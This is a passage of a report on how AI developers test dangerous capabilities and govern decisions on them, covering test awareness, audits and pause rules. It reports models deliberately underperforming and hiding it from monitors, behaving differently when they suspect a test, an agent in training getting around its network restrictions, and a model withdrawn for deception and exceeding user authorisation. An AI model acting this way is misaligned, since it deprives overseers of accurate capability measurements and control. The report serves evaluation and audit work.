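*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the opposite complaint, that time horizons overstate what models can do. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work. Both complaints can be right, since a test can understate a model's ability on tidy tasks and still overstate how useful it would be in an office. Writing an exploit is fairly similar to a benchmark task because it has a clear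 goal and a result the attacker can check, while running a research programme is much less similar.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model realises it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, mixed together, and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best.

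This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. To measure how often they suspect one unprompted, researchers look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning or in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects several of Anthropic's measurements, and *SayDo* (2026) looked for suspicion in simulated robot-control tasks.

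| Setting | Evidence | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests of Astra, in OpenAI's system card | Written reasoning | 41.1% and 50.6%, at two high effort settings |
| Astra on a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6%, against 0.76% in the original work by several models |
| One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, in *The Evaluation Differential* | Written reasoning | About 9% |
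| Coding problems from SWE-bench Verified | Internal activity | About 26% |
| Real conversations with Claude | Internal activity | Under 1% |
| Robot control, in *SayDo* | Written reasoning | 19% with a single exchange, 6% in longer episodes |

These rates vary so much between settings that no single figure describes how aware models are of being tested. The counts from written reasoning are also lower bounds. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but warns that they may recognise a test without writing that down.

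Evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed, and most of it concerns conduct rather than capability. In the robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but suspicion didn't appear to affect outcomes systematically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested, and an evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra so often suspected a test.

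A capability score is less vulnerable, because recognising a test doesn't lower the score unless the model also chooses to do worse. A model may even try harder if it thinks someone is grading it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A developer can also compare the model's success rate in runs where it mentioned a test with its success rate in runs where it didn't.

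### Deliberate underperformance

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform and hide it. When testers told it to do both, it lowered its scores, and the monitors meant to detect this mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment does not show whether Astra would do this without being told to.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check depends on the model writing down its intentions, and OpenAI found that Astra has much more control over what it writes than earlier models. Reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is therefore less reassuring from Astra than from GPT-5.

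Researchers have also tried to detect underperformance from the answers alone. Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-choice questions should get about 25% right by luck, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models, and it didn't work. Models told to underperform tended to favour one answer position, such as always choosing B, so they scored roughly at chance. Favouring one position is itself a clue that a model is underperforming, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate the answer pattern of a weaker one.

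Fine-tuning looks more useful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify which. But training the underperforming models on even a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. That is a serious flaw in a method for detecting deliberate underperformance, but it matters much less for capability monitoring, where the developer mainly needs the higher score.

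Methods that alter a model's internals have had some success in experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument* summarises work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work that recovered hidden ability by adding random noise to a model. Researchers had trained or told these models to behave differently, so the results only suggest what might happen with a model that learned to underperform during ordinary training. Outside testers would also need access to the model's internals to use these methods.

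Developers can also compare a model's performance in tests with its performance in real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff and had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. A second model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI used this simulation to study conduct, but a developer could adapt it to look for hidden ability. If a model regularly fixes bugs for the company's engineers that it fails to fix in a test, either the test is flawed or the model isn't making a full effort. The method works best for programming and AI research, which staff do every day. It is of little use for biological weapons, since staff should not be doing that work and there should be no real use to compare with the tests.

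### How much effort is enough

Testing cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. Someone may always find a better prompt or a tool that the developer didn't think of, and a model that underperforms skilfully enough would look the same as a weak one. On this view, every claim that a model is below a threshold means only that its developer had found no evidence to the contrary when testing stopped.

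Some searches for prompts and tools that improve a model's score are much more thorough than others. A developer can record how much effort it spent, estimate how much a capable outsider would spend, and predict what the outsider would find. Suppose the checkpoint that solved 38 hacking tasks solved 30 after one engineer-day of work on prompts and tools, 35 after four days and 38 after sixteen. The first fourfold increase in effort added five tasks and the second added three. Specialists think a well-funded criminal group with stolen weights would spend about 250 days, or two more fourfold increases. If the gains keep shrinking at the same rate, the group would solve about 41 tasks, well below the alarm at 50.

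The estimate could still be badly wrong, because improvements don't always arrive gradually. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort rose from 54.8% to 99.9% with a change of harness, which a curve based on small improvements to prompts would not have predicted. Before relying on such a curve, the developer should at least try the tools and settings it uses in its own products. It should also write down what it hasn't tried and how that might change the result. The remaining doubt is also a reason to widen the early-warning margin, which otherwise allows only for the model's improvement between tests.

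### The minimum record

Company reports often give few details about how testers reached their results, according to NPR. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted a standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. A record covering these points can fit on one page. The made-up developer might complete it as follows for the checkpoint that solved 54 tasks.

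| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Week 4 of reinforcement learning, with the file's digital fingerprint and the dates of saving and testing |
| Tasks | Hacking set, version 3, 100 tasks; a search found none of them in the training data |
| Testers | Internal evaluation team; no bonus depends on the launch |
| Refusals | Helpful-only version: 54 solved, none refused. Ordinary version: 41 solved, 19 refused |
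| Harness and tools | Terminal and debugger, no internet; harness keeps earlier reasoning and condenses long histories |
| Computing limit | Highest effort, 20 million tokens per task; 6 runs reached the limit unfinished |
| Attempts | One per task: 54 solved. Five per task: 63 solved at least once |
| Fine-tuning | After training on 40 similar tasks outside the test: 57 solved |
| Cheating | 3 runs, counted as failures; counting them as successes gives 57 |
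| Test awareness | Model mentioned a test in 12 runs and solved 6 of them; it solved 48 of the other 88 |
| Underperformance | Reasoning review found no sign; no check of internal activity |
| Effort | 16 engineer-days and $60,000; a capable attacker might spend 250 days |
| Remaining doubt | More effort might bring the score close to the threshold of 70; nobody has tested attacks lasting more than a day |

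A developer can honestly write "not tried" in some of these rows, but each such entry weakens a claim that the model is below a threshold much more than it weakens a finding of danger. If the model solved 54 tasks without cheating or having seen the answers, the alarm should go off even if the testers used poor tools and made no further effort.

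## Turning results into decisions inside the company

The imaginary developer paused its training run when the model solved 54 hacking tasks because it had decided months earlier what a score of 50 would mean and who would act on it. Otherwise, its managers would have had to decide this with a launch approaching, when the easiest conclusion is that the test was flawed.

### The decision rule

Between a score and an action there has to be a named owner, a deadline, an alarm level fixed in advance, a list of permitted responses, and a written reason for any departure. The made-up developer has the first three. Its plan doesn't yet cover a head of safety who is on holiday, or one who reads the score and puts off deciding. A fuller rule might be:

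When a checkpoint scores 50 or more, the head of safety, or her deputy if she is away, has two days to choose a response and record the reasons. If neither records a decision in time, the run pauses automatically. Only the chief executive can overrule the decision, and only in writing. The board's safety committee receives a copy the same day.

| Response | When it fits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
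| Retest | Someone has found a specific fault in the test | Both scores stay on file, and access stays restricted until the new result arrives |
| Restrict access | The main worry is theft, or misuse by staff | The record names who keeps access and why |
| Add safeguards | Training could continue in a more isolated environment | The new safeguard passes its own test before work resumes |
| Pause | Nobody can show that the existing safeguards are enough | The record states what would allow a restart and who approves it |

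Of the possible responses to a test result, retesting is the easiest to abuse. If the alarm threshold is 50%, a checkpoint with a true success rate of 54% will score below it on a sample of 100 tasks nearly one time in five. A team that can run five tests on fresh samples and report the lowest score therefore has a 64% chance of avoiding the alarm.

The automatic pause matters because stopping is expensive. If the run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, two idle days cost $4.8 million, so managers will want to be sure of the danger before they stop. With an automatic pause, they have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

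The 30-minute rule for flagged agents in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also makes pausing the default, but it still depends on people responding. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report. The company also needs a working off switch. OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own switch, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

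### Who tests, who checks and who audits

A good rule is little use if one person runs the test, checks it and reports it. In the made-up company, the evaluation team runs the 100 tasks and files the score. A separate checking team approves the test plan before training starts, repeats a sample of the tests, and can object if the engineers gave the model poor tools. The internal auditor checks whether both teams followed the plan, and whether the head of safety saw the score and decided on time. A board committee receives the auditor's report before managers can edit it, and can order them to fix the problems the auditor finds. The White House Accord divides the work in a similar way.

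This arrangement takes time and lets more people learn what an unreleased model can do. If the checking team sits far from the researchers, it may also fail to notice that they have added hacking exercises to the training.

OpenAI integrated its safety and research teams more closely in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new post combines research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says he wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

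Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives the case for and against integrating a safety team into research. A team that arrives at the end finds problems after researchers have made many of the important decisions, but an independent team can push back against people whose job is to make the model more capable. The first argument is a good reason to put the people who run the tests among the researchers. The people who check the tests should still report to someone outside research management, because their job is to find faults in work that the research managers want to finish.

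OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee on its foundation's board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's newer safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, but says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Because that step is optional, an auditor can't fault the company for skipping it.

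### What an internal auditor would do

Listed companies and banks normally have an internal audit function, which reports to the board on whether the company's controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the choices an AI developer would face in setting one up. It reports little evidence that anyone was yet providing assurance about developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety policies.

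The auditor could examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing a model includes checking whether a test of dangerous capabilities reflects what the model can do. Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they require scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date fastest. Auditing systems such as access controls and logs is cheaper, because ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills.

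Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, but they can give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures but left known security flaws unpatched. An auditor of capability monitoring could check whether procedures are followed in practice by tracing a single score from the checkpoint to the board's minutes.

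Staffing an audit team involves a trade-off between independence and secrecy. In-house auditors know the company and can keep its secrets, but outsiders may not trust them, and those who come from the safety teams may audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may also want to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists, though this arrangement makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a finding and who follows it up. A company can change its approach over time. Monzo, a British bank, went from fully outsourced audit to a mixture and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

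Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about AI models to become outdated sooner, so they suggest auditing the fastest-changing areas more often and conducting rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after a surprise. Even a rapid review would take longer than the four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the imaginary model passed its alarm. So an auditor can't be the one who stops a run, and can only check afterwards whether the person responsible acted. Automated checks are faster. A script could compare test due dates with the test records every night, but someone would have to build it, secure its data and check that it works.

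An audit's value depends heavily on access. Policies and organisation charts alone show only what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show what staff actually do, which can be worse than the written procedures suggest. Auditors found, for example, that Boeing staff systematically failed to follow the company's written procedures for making the 737 MAX. To check the tests, the auditor also needs results and logs, and sometimes the model's weights. Sharing the weights increases the risk of theft, which the company can reduce by holding time-limited sessions in a secure room. If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues recommend that the auditor explicitly offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

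### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI set the relevant rule long before it tested Astra. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. The table shows what the company announced about the decision on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider could verify from public documents |
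|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical. It was pausing Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. | The date of the announcement and the definition of Critical, but no scores, alarm level or checkpoint |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads were still paused, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. | That OpenAI made the claim; it published no list of paused work and no computing records |
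| 28 August | It restarted the large run after putting new requirements in place. | Only that OpenAI reported this four days later |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release. Advanced cyber use would start with a small group of testers. | Whether ordinary users face limits; the newly found flaws, once the software's makers publish fixes |

OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, as an early warning should allow. It restricted work 25 days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and it published its conclusion within a day. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research.

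The public record is weakest on how early the warning came. OpenAI based its August conclusion on evaluations from "the past few days" but didn't say when it had previously tested Astra for the same capabilities. If the previous test was a week earlier, the monitoring worked well, but if it was three months earlier, Astra may have had critical capabilities for weeks under weaker security. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier conduct monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, so it may not know everything its models did before then.

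On 18 August, OpenAI presented its two-week pause in reinforcement learning as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence on Astra. On 1 September, it described the pause as a way to harden training infrastructure after the attack. Both accounts can be true, but an outsider can't tell whether the attack alone would have led OpenAI to pause the same training.

In the September announcement, OpenAI both classified Astra as over the threshold and cleared it for release. OpenAI had defined the threshold, interpreted the tests, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It did publish some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to talk it into prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

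The restricted release is the easiest step to check, because users will notice when Astra refuses a request or stops their work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity could be interrupted.

A regulator may have had little power over OpenAI's August decision to pause the Astra work. OpenAI made that decision under its Preparedness Framework, but the law makes a separate document enforceable, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the Californian and European rules. That document covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal deployment, so it may not cover the decision.

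### A safety case before training continues

A safety case requires a company to show that continuing is safe, even if no high score has set off an alarm and made it reconsider its safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using them for decisions about developing AI, including training it, and about deploying it.

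On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Eight days earlier, an agent in training had got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as a long-term aim. The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

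Under the proposal, several senior people, including the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Staff would also write pre-mortems, accounts of how the run might go wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that companies would store agents' transcripts where nobody could alter them, and use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes.

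These guidelines mostly concern alignment, containment and monitoring, but the argument still depends on capability. A sandbox that can hold a model that solves 38 hacking tasks may not hold one that solves 54. The made-up developer could write:

> Training can continue for four weeks because the model cannot escape its sandbox. Our security team and the latest checkpoint each spent ten days trying to break out and failed. This argument no longer holds if any checkpoint solves more than 60 hacking tasks.

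The expiry condition stops the company from relying on an argument about a weaker model. It also gives the evaluation team a reason to send each new score to the people who approved the run.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. That is a strong point after OpenAI's reorganisation, since the head of safety could now report to the executive in charge of research.

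He also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would instead allow training only if the models don't interfere with other people's systems. If the performance reviews cut managers' pay when an incident occurs on their run, managers have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents.

By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation followed an alignment finding, so it doesn't show what the company would do after a high capability score. According to thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as normal business and thought users would not have liked the model, so it is also weak evidence that OpenAI will accept a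 large commercial cost.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A safety case only matters if the company will stop when it can't make one. METR found that developers' policies commonly include conditions for halting development, but Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

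The main argument for such a change is that a pause by one careful company may not make anyone safer if its rivals continue. They could take the lead with weaker safeguards, and the company that paused would lose influence over the technology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI now wants common standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

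But the new condition removes the pledge when it would be most useful. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so every company could use the same reasoning to continue with a model it couldn't make safe. The condition also makes the decision harder to audit. Besides checking the model's capabilities and safeguards, an auditor would also have to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on rivals' unreleased models.

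Companies can still pause without a pledge. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but outsiders can't tell from it what result would make the company do so again.

### How decisions go wrong

A company can defeat its own rule by moving the threshold after it sees the result. Suppose the hypothetical model scores 54 on Monday, and on Wednesday a committee raises the alarm threshold from 50 to 60 because of new expert advice. The advice may be correct, since specialists do learn that some tests exaggerate danger. The warning signs are that the experts knew the score before they gave their advice, that the new threshold is just above the latest result, and that nobody has applied it to older models. Another is that the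 company only ever raises its thresholds. A company can guard against this problem by keeping every dated version of the rule and applying the old one to any model it had already begun to test.

Release pressure can also lead people to skip or shorten tests. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, writes that the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. California similarly alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so his account deserves weight, but neither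 his criticism nor California's unproven allegation shows that anyone skipped a particular capability test.

The test records would be better evidence. Suppose three of a developer's twelve tests were late, and they were the only three due in the month before a launch. If lateness were unrelated to the launch, that pattern would occur only once in 220 cases. Other signs are tests with fewer attempts than the plan required, release approvals dated before the results, and frequent claims that a new checkpoint is too similar to the last one to need testing. A launch date that never moves, however many alarms go off, suggests that the tests aren't influencing the decision.

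Sometimes the test happens on time but the result never reaches the person who has to act, even if nobody hides it. The engineer may report "54, with six runs unfinished at the computing limit", a manager may shorten this to "slightly above the alarm", and the executive summary may read "broadly in line with expectations". Each version is defensible, but the head of safety never learns that the model might have scored higher with more time. Signs of this failure include a decision record that mentions neither the score nor the checkpoint, and a message about the result that the head of safety opened only after approving the next stage.

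Public complaints from staff can be another sign that warnings aren't reaching decision-makers, but they should be interpreted carefully. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed sent an open letter to its board members and safety committees. They had already lost their jobs, so the letter doesn't show that warnings from current staff fail to reach decision-makers. Records of what the board received while the researchers still worked there would be more informative.

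## How an outside auditor tests the monitoring

The made-up developer now has a testing plan, an alarm at 50 tasks, a head of safety with two days to decide, and an internal auditor. An outside auditor who arrives a year later has to judge whether this system would have caught a dangerous model, without having watched it operate. Financial auditors can't watch every payment either, so they test the company's controls, the procedures meant to prevent or detect errors.

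Two of their standards are useful here. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit American listed companies, and PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the rules for auditing the controls behind a company's financial statements. The international equivalent for other subjects is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers assurance on almost anything except past financial results, so an auditor could apply it to capability monitoring. An audit that borrows from both would have seven steps:

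1. Agree the criteria, meaning the rules that the auditor will hold the company to.
2. Map the controls, from the harm down to the individual test.
3. Test their design.
4. Test their operation over the whole year.
5. Repeat selected measurements.
6. Grade the failures.
7. Write the opinion.

### Criteria and levels of assurance

Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people who will use the auditor's report must be able to see them. If the criteria fall short and the company won't change them, the auditor normally has to turn down the engagement. A promise to test "at appropriate intervals" isn't reliable, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company had kept it, while they would agree about the made-up developer's 14-day rule.

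The alarm at 50 is harder to audit. An auditor can easily check whether the company acted on scores of 50 or more, but someone also has to judge whether 50 is the right number. Financial auditors measure a company's controls against a recognised framework that somebody else wrote. AI has no equivalent, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards. The auditor must therefore either accept the company's criteria and tell readers so, or hire specialists to judge them.

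The auditor and the company also agree on a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively, for example, "The company ran every test that was due." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes something like "Nothing came to our attention that suggests the company missed a test." A hurried reader may not notice the difference, so the IAASB requires the auditor to warn in a limited assurance report that the assurance is substantially lower.

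One report can contain separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. This suits capability monitoring, because an auditor can verify dates much more firmly than a claim that a test brought out everything a model could do.

### Following one checkpoint through the company

The PCAOB has auditors work from the top down, starting with the overall risks and asking "what could go wrong?" until they reach individual controls. For the made-up developer, the worst outcome is that a model crosses the hacking threshold while 400 people can access its weights and nobody responsible knows. The controls against this are the triggers, the test, the checking team's review, the alarm, the automatic pause and the copy sent to the board committee.

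The auditor then does a walkthrough, which in accounting means following one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff. Here the auditor could take the checkpoint that solved 54 tasks and follow it from the trigger to the board's copy of the decision. At each stage, the auditor asks the person responsible what they would do if something went wrong. If the engineer replies that after an overnight test crash she would wait for the next test in two weeks, the auditor has found a gap that the written plan doesn't show.

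A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the failure when a competent person with enough authority follows it. Testing every two months is poorly designed, even if the company never misses a date, because the imaginary model gained 16 tasks in two weeks. A well-designed control can still fail in operation if people don't follow it or the person in charge lacks the authority or skill. For instance, the two-day decision rule isn't operating as designed if a research executive can overrule the head of safety with a phone call.

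### Testing whether the controls operated

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperforming the control. Asking is never enough on its own. If the head of safety says the company paused its training run, the auditor can check the computing logs to see whether the chips stopped work on that run.

The table gives a test for each of the five points of failure.

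| Point of failure | What the auditor does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator is wrong | Asks specialists who haven't seen the scores to choose their own indicator; checks whether models that score higher also do better in a realistic simulation | Written reasons for the indicator and threshold; results of several older models on both tests |
| The test comes at the wrong time | Works out every due date independently and matches each one to a test | Computing logs, checkpoint dates, the plan in force at the time |
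| The score understates the model | Repeats the test as recorded, then has other engineers try to beat the score; plants a model with a hidden ability | Saved checkpoints, tools and settings, a version without refusals, full transcripts |
| People ignore the result | Traces every score of 50 or more to a decision; sends a false alarm as a drill | Messages with times, decision records, logs of access and of paused work |
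| The record is false or missing | Matches each record to the checkpoint's digital fingerprint; looks for test jobs that have no filed result | Raw logs that the evaluation team cannot edit |

The outside auditor can use some of the internal auditor's work, such as a nightly script that looks for overdue tests. How much of it they can use depends on the internal auditor's competence and objectivity, and on the risk. For tests near the threshold, the outside auditor should redo the work. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests and timing from year to year, so that the company can't prepare only for the checks it expects.

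An audit of capability monitoring should cover every day of the audit period, because fixing the monitoring schedule in October won't recover weights that somebody stole in March. A financial auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on controls as of one date, usually the end of the year. If the company replaces a broken control in October and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor can still find the controls effective in December. This makes sense for accounts because the company can correct its books before it publishes them.

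### Repeating a measurement

To repeat a test, the auditor needs the same checkpoint, tasks, tools and settings. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, and that doing so often exposes mistakes in the original set-up or shows that small changes in the prompt strongly affect the result. It also warns that exact repetition may be impossible, partly because models give different answers each time.

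Suppose the auditor repeats the test on which the model scored 54 and gets 47. If the model had a 54% chance on every task, two honestly conducted runs would differ by more than 14 tasks only about 5% of the time. The real spread should be smaller, because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The 7-task gap is therefore unremarkable, but one above 14 would need an explanation.

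This makes a common form of cheating hard to catch with one repeat. An engineer who runs a test five times and files the lowest score lowers the recorded score by only about six tasks on average. But the auditor can repeat several tests and look for a pattern. If the engineers filed honest scores, the auditor's score should be higher about half the time. If they filed the lowest of five, it should be higher about five times in six, or in 10 of 12 repeats. Honest filing would produce 10 or more out of 12 only about 2% of the time. The auditor may be able to settle the question sooner by checking the computing logs, which would list five test jobs for one filed result.

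### Planting a model with a hidden ability

Repeating a test can confirm that the evaluation team recorded the score correctly, but the repeat will miss the same hidden abilities that the first test missed. To find out whether the team's process would uncover a hidden ability, the auditor can plant a checkpoint with an ability that the auditor knows about and the team doesn't.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) developed the main tool for this. A password-locked model shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password, so researchers can prove the ability is there and then test whether others can find it without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to reveal the ability. Reinforcement learning also often worked, but less reliably.

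The most relevant published trial is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Of its five models, two underperformed on purpose and three were harmless decoys. In the first 160 person-hours, the investigators could not train the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed but got only two of the five right, slightly fewer than random guessing would average. Results from one team and five models can't establish a general detection rate, especially for models that learn to underperform without anyone training them to.

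An auditor could copy several of the trial's rules. Each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password, which proved that it had the ability. The trial also included decoys, which penalised investigators who accused every model. A referee enforced the rules, and the teams first played a practice game to look for information leaks.

A planted test is useless if a leak lets the team recognise it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted flaws in models and GPT-6 Astra acted as the auditor. To guard against leaks, they checked that each of the 32 flawed models answered in the same form as its clean version. They also kept every call Astra made to its tool and counted those that tried to inspect the tool instead of querying the model. Similarly,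 a planted checkpoint needs an ordinary file size, name and place in the schedule, and the auditor should log any attempt to find out where it came from.

For the made-up developer, the safest model to plant is an existing checkpoint that solves 54 hacking tasks, locked so that it appears to solve 30, because this creates no new dangerous ability. The auditor can also give partial credit. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with deliberately inserted misbehaviour, credits a technique if its output would point an uninformed auditor in the right direction. An engineer who writes "odd pattern of failures, worth a closer look" has done better than one who records a score of 30 without comment, but the auditor should then check whether anyone followed up.

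Auditors could supplement the planted test with a method that reads a model's internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, which looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. The adapted version aims to distinguish an answer that a model is hiding from one it never knew. It works on models that nobody has trained to evade it, so a negative result would be weak evidence that an ability is absent if someone might have deliberately hidden it.

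Passing a planted test is weak evidence of a good process. If a team finds five out of five planted cases, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the team finds more than about 55% of such cases. To show that it finds more than 90%, the team would have to find 29 out of 29. A miss is more informative than a pass, and the PCAOB similarly requires less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works.

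The auditor can test the decision process in the same way. With the board committee's consent, the auditor enters a false score of 58 on a Friday evening and checks whether the head of safety or her deputy decides within two days. Someone on the committee should be ready to end the drill before it idles a cluster that costs millions of dollars a day.

### How many tests to examine

Suppose the developer had 400 tests due during the year, across all its training runs and the dangers it tracks. The auditor counts a test as a lapse if it was missing, late, wrongly recorded or not followed by a required decision. The auditor then picks some of the 400 at random to check.

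If a fraction *p* of the tests are defective, an auditor who examines *n* tests has a chance of about (1 − *p*)^*n* of finding no defective ones. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no defective tests among 59 can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the tests were defective. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor needs 299 tests with no defective ones. One defective test among the 59 would raise the limit to about 8%, and the auditor would have to examine 93 tests in total, with no other defective ones, to bring it back to 5%.

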